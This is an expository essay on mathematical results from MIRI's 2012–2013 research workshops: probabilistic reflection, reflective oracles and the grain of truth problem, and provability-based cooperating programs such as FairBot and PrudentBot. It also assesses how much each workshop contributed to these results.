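### Three questions and a test

The views differ first on **whether the meetings caused the results**. The organisers' case depends on the claim that they did, while someone who traces the ideas to earlier work would give the meetings much less credit.

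They also differ on **whether the workshops brought in mathematicians who would not have come otherwise**. Su3, a pseudonymous critic quoted in *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), dismissed Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's attention to MIRI's cause as advertising. Su3 said popular books were not the way to get researchers to notice an organisation, and asked how many of these prominent supporters had published in computer science or pure mathematics.

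If few mathematicians came, the reason may have been differences in culture and communication rather than the mathematics. In a conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that these differences were probably a bigger obstacle for MIRI than the amount of background argument a newcomer had to absorb. Steinhardt would have started with the harm done by badly engineered software and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had already drafted such an account, but some people were not excited by it. He also reported that the researchers MIRI most wanted often complained that its work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand.

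Lastly, people disagree about **whether the results were valuable**, which could mean as mathematics or for safety. LaVictoire described his work on cooperation as a "toy universe" for studying decision theory. Steinhardt could have accepted that description without changing his mind about the research programme.

To help judge how much a workshop contributed to a result, we can separate what existed before the meeting, what the participants added there, and what they or others did afterwards. Earlier work includes drafts, forum posts and conversations held elsewhere. Later work includes corrections, publication and any software that puts the idea into practice.

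Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle, called parametric polymorphism, shows why the separation matters, because dating the whole achievement by its last paper would miss most of its history. The idea existed before April 2013, participants at that month's workshop improved it, and Fallenstein and Soares presented a version at a conference in 2014. Ramana Kumar, who had attended the Oxford workshop, later worked with Fallenstein on a paper about reflection in HOL, a computer system for checking proofs. In a document published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, a reviewer declined to credit that paper with the idea because Fallenstein had proposed it earlier. The reply was that the paper had been chosen mainly for Kumar's work on the theorem prover.

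The evidence for the middle stage is often the thinnest. According to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, the participants did some of that month's writing after the workshop, so a report's date does not show when someone had the idea. The case study on cooperation relies partly on what contributors remembered. Even a complete chronology would not prove that a meeting was necessary, since the same people might have found the same proof by email a month later. That is less likely if no one had made progress on the problem for a long time, or if the people who solved it had not been in touch before.

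## Probabilistic reflection and the first workshop

At the November 2012 workshop, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found a way for a formal language to accurately describe the probabilities of its own sentences. They wrote it up as "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". Tarski's theorem says that an arithmetical language cannot define its own truth, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* called the result a "loophole" in that theorem.

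They wanted a loophole because of the trust step in the Löbian obstacle. An agent can state in general that whatever it proves is true only if it has a word for truth that applies to its own language.

Logicians usually respond to Tarski's theorem in one of two ways, and neither satisfied the four authors. One is to define truth for a language in a second, richer language. Truth in the richer language then needs a third, so the agent never has a word for truth in the language it is using. The other is to accept that some sentences, such as the liar, are neither true nor false. The authors objected that such a language has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and that it leaves many harmless self-referring statements undefined along with the paradoxes. They proposed assigning probabilities to sentences instead.

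### Coherent probabilities

Let L be a language and T a theory in L, such as set theory, that can describe numbers and coded sentences. A model of T is a structure in which all the axioms of T hold. Every sentence of L is either true or false in a given model, but a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes is true in some models of T and false in others.

An assignment P of numbers to sentences is coherent if there is a probability measure μ on models such that, for every sentence φ,

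P(φ) = μ({M : φ is true in M}).

P(φ) is thus the chance that φ is true in a model drawn at random from μ. P must also give probability 1 to the axioms of T, so that only models of T are drawn.

A coherent P gives every tautology probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0. It also satisfies P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ), because the models in which φ is true divide into those where ψ is true and those where ψ is false.

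These conditions are also enough for coherence, provided that P takes values from 0 to 1 and gives logically equivalent sentences the same value. The proof uses a random process that builds a theory by going through a list of all sentences. If the theory so far does not settle the next sentence φ, the process adds either φ or ¬φ, choosing φ with its conditional probability given the sentences already added. The finished theory settles every sentence and is consistent, so it has a model. The conditional probability of each sentence can change at each step, but its expected value stays the same, and it ends at 0 or 1. The chance that it ends at 1 therefore equals the sentence's original probability under P, so the process supplies the measure μ.

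A coherent P gives probability 1 to every theorem of T, including those whose shortest proofs would take longer than the age of the universe to check. The result therefore concerns a reasoner with unlimited time and does not address logical uncertainty.

### The reflection principle

Now add a new symbol, Prob, to the language, and call the larger language L′. The symbol should stand for P itself. Coherence alone does not ensure this: a coherent P could give φ probability 1 and also give probability 0 to the sentence "Prob(φ) = 1". The reflection principle connects the symbol to the assignment. For every sentence φ of L′ and all fractions a and b:

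If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1.

If P gives φ the value 0.62, for instance, it must give probability 1 to the sentence "Prob(φ) lies between 0.61 and 0.63", and to the same sentence with any narrower bounds around 0.62. Conversely, if P gives any positive probability to "a ≤ Prob(φ) ≤ b", then P(φ) lies between a and b, inclusive. Otherwise P(φ) would lie in some interval outside those bounds, and P would have to give probability 1 to Prob(φ) lying there too.

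The strict inequalities are essential, as we can see from a sentence about its own probability. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to "Prob(G) < 0.3". There are three cases:

- If P(G) were less than 0.3, P would give probability 1 to "Prob(G) < 0.3". That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1, which is not less than 0.3.
- If P(G) were greater than 0.3, P would give probability 1 to "Prob(G) > 0.3". G would then be certainly false, so P(G) would be 0.
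- If P(G) is exactly 0.3, the principle requires only that P give probability 1 to Prob(G) lying in each open interval around 0.3. Some of every such interval lies below 0.3 and some above, so G remains undecided and can have probability 0.3.

So P(G) must be 0.3. But P cannot give probability 1 to the sentence "Prob(G) = 0.3", because that sentence implies that G is false, and P(G) would then be 0. If we used ≤ in place of <, we could set both a and b to 0.3, and the principle would require P to give that sentence probability 1.

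The error allowed here is smaller than any positive fraction. P gives probability 1 to "Prob(G) is within 1/10 of 0.3", to "within 1/100", and so on, but gives probability 0.3 to Prob(G) being below 0.3. The only ordinary real number that close to 0.3 is 0.3 itself. But T also has non-standard models, which contain infinitesimals, positive quantities smaller than 1/n for every ordinary number n. At least 30 per cent of the weight of μ must fall on such models.

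If we replace 0.3 by 1, the share rises to 100 per cent. Let H be equivalent to "Prob(H) < 1". The same reasoning gives P(H) = 1, so P gives probability 1 to the statement that Prob(H) is less than 1. An agent with these beliefs would also give probability 1 to each of the sentences "Prob(H) > 1 − 1/n", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but probability 0 to the statement that this holds for every n.

### Why such an assignment exists

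So far we have seen only that G does not produce a contradiction. The authors also had to show that a single P can satisfy the principle for every sentence at once. They used a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani about maps that send each point to a set of points, which gives conditions under which some point is sent to a set that contains that point.

G alone shows the idea. Suppose one assignment gives G the value x, and a second assignment describes the first correctly, up to arbitrarily small error. If x is below 0.3, the second assignment must give G the value 1. If x is above 0.3, it must give G the value 0. If x is exactly 0.3, it may give G any value from 0 to 1. Plotted against x, the second assignment's possible values form a step with a vertical line at 0.3. An assignment that describes itself correctly must give G the same value in both roles, so it corresponds to a point where the step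 meets the diagonal. They meet only once, on the vertical line at 0.3. Without that line, the diagonal would pass through a gap and never meet the step.

The full proof does this for all sentences together. The space A consists of every coherent assignment on L′ that gives probability 1 to the axioms of T. Each assignment is a point with one coordinate, from 0 to 1, for every sentence. The map f sends a point P to a set f(P), which contains every assignment in A that describes P correctly. More exactly, Q belongs to f(P) if Q(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1 whenever a < P(φ) < b. The authors then checked the conditions of the theorem:

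1. A is not empty. Take one model of T, interpret Prob in any way, and give each sentence 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is false.
2. A is convex, which means that the average of two points in A, with any weights, is also in A. Averaging two coherent assignments simply averages their measures on models.
3. A is compact. The space of all assignments of values from 0 to 1 is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, and the conditions for coherence are equations that survive taking limits.
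4. f(P) is never empty. Take a model of T and interpret Prob as a table of the values that P assigns. The values are already fixed, so this involves no circularity.
5. f(P) is convex. If two assignments both give a sentence probability 1, so does any average of them.
6. f has a closed graph. Suppose that P₁, P₂, … approach P, that Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and that each Qₙ describes Pₙ correctly. Then Q must describe P correctly. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) for all large n, so Qₙ(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1 for those n, and the limit Q gives 1 as well.

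The last condition depends on the strict inequalities. If P(φ) were exactly b, the values Pₙ(φ) could approach it from above, and the Qₙ would never have to give probability 1 to "Prob(φ) ≤ b".

The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem gives a P that belongs to f(P). This P describes itself correctly, so it satisfies the reflection principle.

### From a week of failures to a public draft

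According to Yudkowsky, Christiano arrived at the workshop with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem to get consistent reflection. The group spent the week trying one version after another, and each failed. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, the group had a version that seemed to work.

MIRI published an early draft in 2013, and Gowers and other mathematicians commented on it within hours. One reader noticed that the main theorem, as printed, applied the reflection principle only to sentences of the original language L. Those sentences don't contain Prob, so the theorem would not have covered self-reference. The proof already covered L′, and Christiano corrected the theorem's statement.

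Readers also noticed that the draft's account of coherence omitted the requirement that equivalent sentences get equal values. Without it, nobody in an online discussion could derive even P(φ ∧ ψ) = P(ψ ∧ φ). The person who wrote *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* was no longer convinced that the three listed conditions were enough. One commenter showed that adding the requirement makes the condition on contradictions unnecessary. If q is a contradiction, then q ∧ q and q ∧ ¬q are both equivalent to q, so P(q) = P(q) + P(q), which makes P(q) zero. The mathematician John Baez had also thought the condition on contradictions unnecessary.

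Neither mistake damaged the main result, and readers found both because MIRI had released a draft. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* records that Christiano presented the work at Harvard's logic series in October 2013. The promised application to set theory was much less secure. It would have given every property φ a set S such that x belongs to S with the same probability that x has φ. When Yudkowsky announced the draft, he warned that this part was at an even earlier stage and might easily not work out.

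### What the theorem leaves unsolved

The proof is non-constructive. It shows that a suitable P exists but gives no procedure for calculating its values, so no program could use the result as it stands.

Another limit matters more for the Löbian obstacle. P satisfies the reflection principle, but P cannot give probability 1 to the general statement that it is coherent and satisfies the principle for all sentences. Call that statement R, and take the sentence H again, which is equivalent to "Prob(H) < 1". The argument runs as follows:

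1. Assume R, and suppose that Prob(H) < 1. By R, the sentence "Prob(H) < 1" has probability 1, and so does H, which is equivalent to it. So Prob(H) = 1, contrary to the supposition.
2. R therefore implies that Prob(H) = 1, and hence that H is false.
3. If P gave R probability 1, it would have to give H probability 0.
4. But P satisfies the reflection principle. If P(H) is 0, then P gives probability 1 to "Prob(H) < 1", and so to H. This is a contradiction.

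An agent with such a P can rely on each particular instance of reflection but cannot be fully confident in the general law. It would need the general law in order to approve a successor, so allowing probabilities between 0 and 1 doesn't by itself remove the Löbian obstacle.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that an agent cannot even start with a small probability for R and raise it as evidence comes in, because P cannot give R any positive probability. The post grew out of work with Christiano and Fallenstein on this plan. In the comments, readers asked whether a fixed margin of error would help. One thought a suitable liar sentence would defeat that too, at least for small margins, but had not checked the argument carefully.

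Using P to make decisions also causes trouble. Drescher described a case like this. An agent can take option B, which pays 5, or option A, which pays 10 if a sentence K is false and nothing if it is true. K is equivalent to "Prob(K) < 0.1", so P(K) = 0.1 and option A should be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. But suppose P assigns probability 0 to the agent taking A. The agent calculates the value of A from the probability of K given A, which is Prob(K and A) divided by Prob(A). Reflection ensures only that both numbers are smaller than every positive fraction, and the ratio of two such numbers can be anything. If P assigns probability 1 to the ratio being above one half, A appears to be worth less than 5. The agent then takes B, so the probability of 0 for A is correct.

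Fallenstein found that putting things off could also be a problem. An agent that has to press a button at some step can leave it to its next version, which can do the same, and so on forever. Under probabilistic reflection, each version can still be confident that a later one will press the button. The theory's infinitesimals come with infinite "numbers", so "at some step" may refer to a step that no actual agent ever reaches.

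### Other accounts of self-referential probability

Participants in the April 2013 workshop worked out an improved reflection principle. The post on self-coherence also mentions a stronger version of the original theorem, in which P satisfies the reflection principle and gives probability 1 to its own coherence. Nobody had written up the proof when the post appeared. The limits above still apply to that version, because coherence is only part of R.

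Philosophers of logic took up the same questions with other tools. Catrin Campbell-Moore, in *How to express self-referential probability*, adapted Saul Kripke's theory of truth. Kripke starts with no sentence about truth settled, then repeatedly settles those that follow from what is already settled, until nothing changes. The liar sentence never gets a truth value. In Campbell-Moore's version, the theory may settle only bounds on a problematic sentence's probability, for example that it is at least 0 and at most 1, without settling whether it is above 0 or below 1. Christiano's group avoided such gaps and accepted infinitesimal errors instead. Campbell-Moore's paper cites their draft, so the result reached academic logic fairly quickly.

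*Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb 2019) gives sentences probabilities that reflect how often they come out true during a process of revision. The process starts with a guess about which sentences are true and revises it repeatedly, and it may never settle. "0 = 0" soon stays true, while the liar sentence ("This sentence is not true") keeps switching between true and false.

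*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) contains a short proof that shows why the infinitesimal errors are hard to avoid. The proof assumes the rule that if a sentence has probability 1, so does the statement that it has probability 1. Let λ be equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, the rule would give probability 1 to the statement that it does, and so to the negation of λ. A sentence and its negation cannot both have probability 1, so λ does not have probability 1. But that is what λ states, so the theory has proved λ and must give it probability 1. The rule therefore makes the theory inconsistent. Christiano's group avoid this contradiction because their principle never requires certainty about an exact value.

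Tarski's theorem still applies when arithmetic is interpreted only in the standard model, that of the ordinary numbers. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses an older framework with this restriction, due to Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir. A probability function there gives 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. If arithmetic could define the function, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The paper concludes that a definable prior can represent beliefs only about non-arithmetical sentences. The P of the 2012 theorem falls outside this framework because the sentence H forces P to assign all its probability to non-standard models.

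Researchers around MIRI also looked for a probabilistic substitute for Löb's theorem, which shows that the sentence "I am provable" is provable in PA. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014), written after a MIRIx workshop, began as an attempt to prove such a result for similar self-referential sentences. The reflection principle alone does not settle some of them. For example, a sentence equivalent to "my probability is greater than 0.3" can consistently have probability 0 or 1.

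### Reflective oracles

The most productive successor applied the same idea to programs instead of sentences. Classical game theory treats the players in a game as a special kind of object. Fallenstein, Christiano and Jessica Taylor, who also worked at MIRI, wanted an agent to treat other agents as ordinary parts of its environment. This is difficult because, as the abstract of their paper *Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains in MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015), if both the players and the environment are ordinary computer programs, a program can be built to do the opposite of whatever another program predicts. Fallenstein said the solution was inspired mainly by the randomised strategies of game theory and Christiano's reflection principle.

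An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. Here the programs may toss coins, and a program may ask about any program, including itself, that uses the same oracle. A question consists of a program T, an input, and a fraction p. If T always halts and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, it answers "yes".
- If T outputs 1 with probability less than p, it answers "no".
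- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test case. A program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and always answering "no" would be wrong because it would always output 1. The oracle must therefore answer "yes" half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability one half. If the threshold were 0.3, the program would output 1 with probability 0.3, just as G has probability 0.3.

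Some programs never halt. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer as though T output 1 with some fixed probability between 0.2 and 0.5. This divides the missing 0.3 between the two outputs, so every program's output probabilities sum to 1. Another program can then find those probabilities to any desired accuracy by querying the oracle about one threshold after another, halving the range each time.

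The first existence proof was again a non-constructive fixed-point argument. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein improved on it in 2016 by showing that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers. No one can tell from the guesses how close they have come, so this is still not a practical method.

### The grain of truth problem

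Reflective oracles led to progress on a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Their setting is a game with infinitely many rounds, in which each player has beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes's rule, and plays a best response. If each player's beliefs give some positive probability to what the others really do (a "grain of truth"), the players learn to predict one another. But the others are also playing best responses to *their* beliefs, so the problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

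Small examples were known. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, let gₜ be the strategy of cooperating until round t or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and defecting from then on. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies has a best response that is also one of them. This class is of little use outside that game, and several later papers proved various kinds of broader solutions impossible.

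Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein considered the class of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. A player in this class can use the oracle to estimate what the others will do, combine the possibilities according to its beliefs, and work out a best response. This calculation is itself a program with the same oracle, so the best response also belongs to the class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the main consequence, that an agent of this kind has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other agents as powerful as itself.

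The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced, somewhat too strongly, that the paper, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), resolved a longstanding open problem. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later wrote that the 2016 version had not fully correctly formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. It had concentrated on games whose rules the players do not know, and there it used Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Kalai and Lehrer had asked about players who simply play their best response.

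The 2025 paper supplies the missing proof for known repeated games. For unknown games, it shows that there are limit-computable strategies under which, in any computable game with several players, the probability that a given player is within a small margin of its best response approaches 1 as the game goes on.

Other recent work uses reflective oracles as a standard tool. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies them, along with a new variant, to agents that learn by predicting both the world and their own actions. Such an agent's predictions can converge on its actual behaviour only if that behaviour is among the hypotheses it considers, which is another form of the grain of truth problem.

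*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies these oracles to prediction by a single agent. Ray Solomonoff's theory combines a large class of hypotheses and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. The combined predictor is harder to compute than the hypotheses it was meant to cover. Giving both the predictor and the hypotheses an ordinary oracle makes them more powerful but leaves the same gap between them. With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to the class of hypotheses it combines.

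Kusum uses this to show that the predictor can learn a partial pattern. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Earlier work had shown that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this pattern. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd ones. This hypothesis belongs to the class, so the predictor can do only a limited amount worse than it. If the rule takes k bits to describe, the predictor's total logarithmic loss on the even bits is at most (k + C) ln 2, where the constant C does not depend on the rule or the length of the sequence. If k + C were 20, the predictor could give the correct even bit a probability below one half at most 20 times.

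### Before, during and after the workshop

According to Yudkowsky, Christiano had the central idea before the workshop began. The Löbian obstacle, which motivated the work, was an even older problem. Someone else may have thought of using probability to avoid the liar paradox. An undated online post, *self-referential probability theory*, reports a failed attempt to derive the paradox for probabilities and suggests that a system with such probabilities might learn its way up Tarski's hierarchy of languages. The post contains only the beginning of a formalisation.

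During the workshop, the four participants turned the idea into a principle that could be proved consistent. The choice between ≤ and < can determine whether a version works, so a week of finding errors in one another's proposals was probably very useful. The evidence for this is one participant's recollection, and there is no public record of the failed versions. Christiano might have reached the same principle alone, but he arrived without it and reached it within about a week of working with the others.

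Most of what followed required work beyond the workshop itself. The authors and their readers repaired the draft, and later participants found that the principle did little to help an agent trust itself or choose an action. Reflective oracles came more than two years later. The workshop contributed an acknowledged inspiration and one of the three authors, Christiano, but the oracles needed their own definition and existence proof. More than twelve years after the workshop, Wyeth and colleagues gave the first full proof of the claim about Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

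## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Participants at the April 2013 workshop studied agents that predict one another by proving theorems in Peano arithmetic (PA), rather than by using a reflective oracle, which is an imaginary device. They found programs that cooperate, if each can read the other's code, in a game where game theorists usually expect both players to defect.

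### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D). They choose separately and play only once. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 2 each if both had cooperated.

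Now suppose each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs C or D. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, but so are two copies of the program "cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to mine, and otherwise defect". The copies cooperate, and a player who switched to another program would get at most 1.

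J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had each described such a program in the 1980s. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the paper that came out of the workshop, calls it CliqueBot. It is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But if someone adds a comment to one copy, or rewrites it in another programming language, the two programs defect against each other. A list of approved opponents would help a little, but someone would have to work it out in advance. If each program instead starts by simulating the other, neither ever finishes.

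### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if it finds a PA proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It can refer to its own code by means of the diagonal lemma. If X(Y) stands for the sentence "X cooperates with Y", FairBot's rule is

FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot).

FairBot cannot be exploited as long as PA proves nothing false about the programs. How FairBot acts against a copy of itself is harder to predict. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, and none of them answered correctly at first. Most expected each program to search for a proof about the other, find none, and defect.

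In fact they cooperate. Take two FairBots, possibly written in different languages. Let A be the sentence that the first cooperates with the second, and B the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A, from the two programs' rules.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
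4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem applied to line 3.

Since PA proves that both programs cooperate, each finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. The argument uses nothing about their code beyond the programs' rules. The two FairBots can even use different formal systems, if both systems can prove everything provable in some common system that is strong enough for the argument.

Mutual defection would also have been consistent with the rules. The proof leads to cooperation because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Swapping the two moves gives a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of this program defect against each other, by the same proof with the moves swapped, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot.

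### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 2 when defecting would have given it 3. Bárász and colleagues regard this as a flaw, arguing that many things that do not respond to predictions of our behaviour can act as CooperateBots. A cold virus, for example, could in principle mutate and make its host much sicker, but the host does not go out and infect friends to reward it for staying mild.

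Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent X only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that X cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, ¬□⊥. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects. If PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, PA would be inconsistent, which the extra axiom rules out. PA+1 can therefore prove that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and so defects. PA alone cannot prove this, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that any sentence lacks a proof.

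To cooperate with DefectBot, PrudentBot would need a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. DefectBot always defects, so no such proof exists, and PrudentBot defects. PA+1 can prove that PrudentBot defects, by the argument just given for FairBot.

PrudentBot can prove that CooperateBot cooperates with it. But CooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot, so there is no proof in PA+1 that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3, while CooperateBot gets 0.

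Against FairBot, the reasoning takes five steps:

1. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot.
2. PA can check that proof, so PA proves that FairBot passes PrudentBot's test about DefectBot.
3. Only the other test remains, so PA proves □FairBot(PrudentBot) → PrudentBot(FairBot).
4. FairBot's own rule gives □PrudentBot(FairBot) → FairBot(PrudentBot).
5. These two implications have the same form as line 1 of the proof for two FairBots. By Löb's theorem, both programs cooperate.

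Two PrudentBots cooperate for a similar reason. PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so each passes the other's test about DefectBot, and their cooperation then follows from Löb's theorem. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it could not cooperate with itself.

The row program's payoffs in all of these matches are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
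| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

No other program in the table does better than PrudentBot against any of the four opponents.

### Settling a match mechanically

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's moves, against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. We can write its rule as a formula in which every mention of a move stands inside a box. PrudentBot's rule is

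PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)).

The part after ∧ expresses a proof in PA+1 as a proof in PA of a statement that begins "if PA is consistent". CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently even if they always make the same moves.

PrudentBot needs its test against a third program to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Suppose that a modal agent considers only its opponent's move against itself, and that PA proves the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA can verify that proof, so it also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates too. The agent has no other information about either opponent, so it must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

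When two modal agents meet, each agent's formula refers to the other's move. Standard theorems about the logic of provability guarantee that the two formulas together have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. Bárász and Herreshoff wrote a program, the model checker, to work out the moves. It uses Kripke semantics, which amounts to filling in a table with levels 0, 1, 2 and so on instead of searching for proofs. The one special rule is that □S is true at a level if S is true at every lower level. Since every move in the formulas stands inside a box, the program can always calculate the next level from the earlier ones.

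| Move | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot against anyone | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

Level 0 has no lower levels, so every statement of the form □S is true there, including □⊥. It represents the case where PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and at each higher level one more system is consistent. Each formula has only finitely many boxes, so the entries in the table stop changing after finitely many levels. All of these systems are in fact consistent, assuming that PA proves no falsehoods, so the final entries are the programs' real moves.

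PrudentBot's match with CooperateBot illustrates the calculation. At level 1, PA is consistent and CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the statement "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" is false. From level 2 upwards, it is also false that PA proves this statement, so PrudentBot defects.

### What April 2013 added

The theorem about two FairBots is older than MIRI's research workshops. Slepnev had described FairBot online in 2010, and Bárász and colleagues credit his unpublished draft with the proof. The workshop's only contribution to this result was to fit it into a wider theory.

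MIRI's case study starts with Slepnev's post of December 2011, which presented joint work with Nesov on a formal model of updateless decision theory. In the model, an agent looks for proofs about the consequences of its actions. If the agent could prove that it will not take some action, it could also prove "if I take this action, I get a million dollars", because an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, but that proof wouldn't help the agent choose. To prevent this, they added a "chicken rule" that makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. They also gave the agent a halting oracle, which reports whether a program ever stops, so it could determine whether a proof existed. In February 2012, Stiennon replaced the programs with formulas of arithmetic and applied the approach to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

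These posts inspired LaVictoire to formalise Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory in a similar way. By April 2012 he thought he had succeeded with a program later called Masquerade. That August, Slepnev found a flaw in it that came from Löb's theorem, and LaVictoire repaired it in September by having Masquerade move between different formal systems. PrudentBot's use of both PA and PA+1 seems to be partly based on this repair. Masquerade had most of the properties that LaVictoire wanted, but it did not cooperate with FairBot.

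Modal agents, the checker and PrudentBot all came from the April workshop. LaVictoire gave a tutorial on Masquerade early on, and the participants' attempts to adjust it led to the idea of a modal agent. The group found an improvement on Masquerade, Christiano's PrudentBot, only after they had the checker. After months of little progress, people working with LaVictoire in person made the advance within three weeks. This is good evidence that the workshop mattered. The evidence for the November 2012 workshop is weaker, because Christiano brought the central idea with him.

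LaVictoire claimed in a draft posted in June 2013 that any unexploitable agent must eventually do badly against some version of a program called WaitFairBot. At the September workshop, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found that the claim was harder to prove than LaVictoire had expected.

In the table of levels, WaitFairBot with parameter K defects at levels 0 to K. At each higher level, it cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every level from K to the one just below. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection at some level, and K can be set higher than that level. WaitFairBot acts exactly like DefectBot up to level K, so the agent defects at level K and WaitFairBot never cooperates with it, although WaitFairBot would have cooperated with CooperateBot.

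Herreshoff worked on a full proof, but it grew so long that LaVictoire cut it from the paper, which gives only a sketch in a footnote. In this case, a later workshop exposed a difficulty, and participants spent time on it for what LaVictoire considered a minor result.

Fallenstein found a more serious gap in December 2013. The draft had not properly shown that two modal agents' moves depend only on their formulas. The checker works from the formulas alone, so without this theorem its answers might not have applied to the programs. Fallenstein supplied the missing arguments, and the paper appeared in January 2014. A workshop at AAAI-14, an artificial intelligence conference, accepted a shortened version, according to MIRI's *New Paper*.

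### Limiting the length of proofs

FairBot as defined above searches through proofs of every length and might never stop. Bárász and colleagues wrote that logicians knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that their results would all carry over. Critch, then at MIRI, considered the question open because the earlier agents could not run on a physical computer. He said Christiano's belief that a bounded result should exist strongly influenced his decision to look for one. This work came almost three years after the April workshop, so the workshop contributed the problem and some of the contacts but not the theorem.

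FairBotₖ searches only for proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Write □ₖS for "S has a proof of at most k characters", in a system like PA that also allows binary numerals and abbreviations. Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k and a computable length limit f(k):

If the system proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is some number k̂ such that it proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

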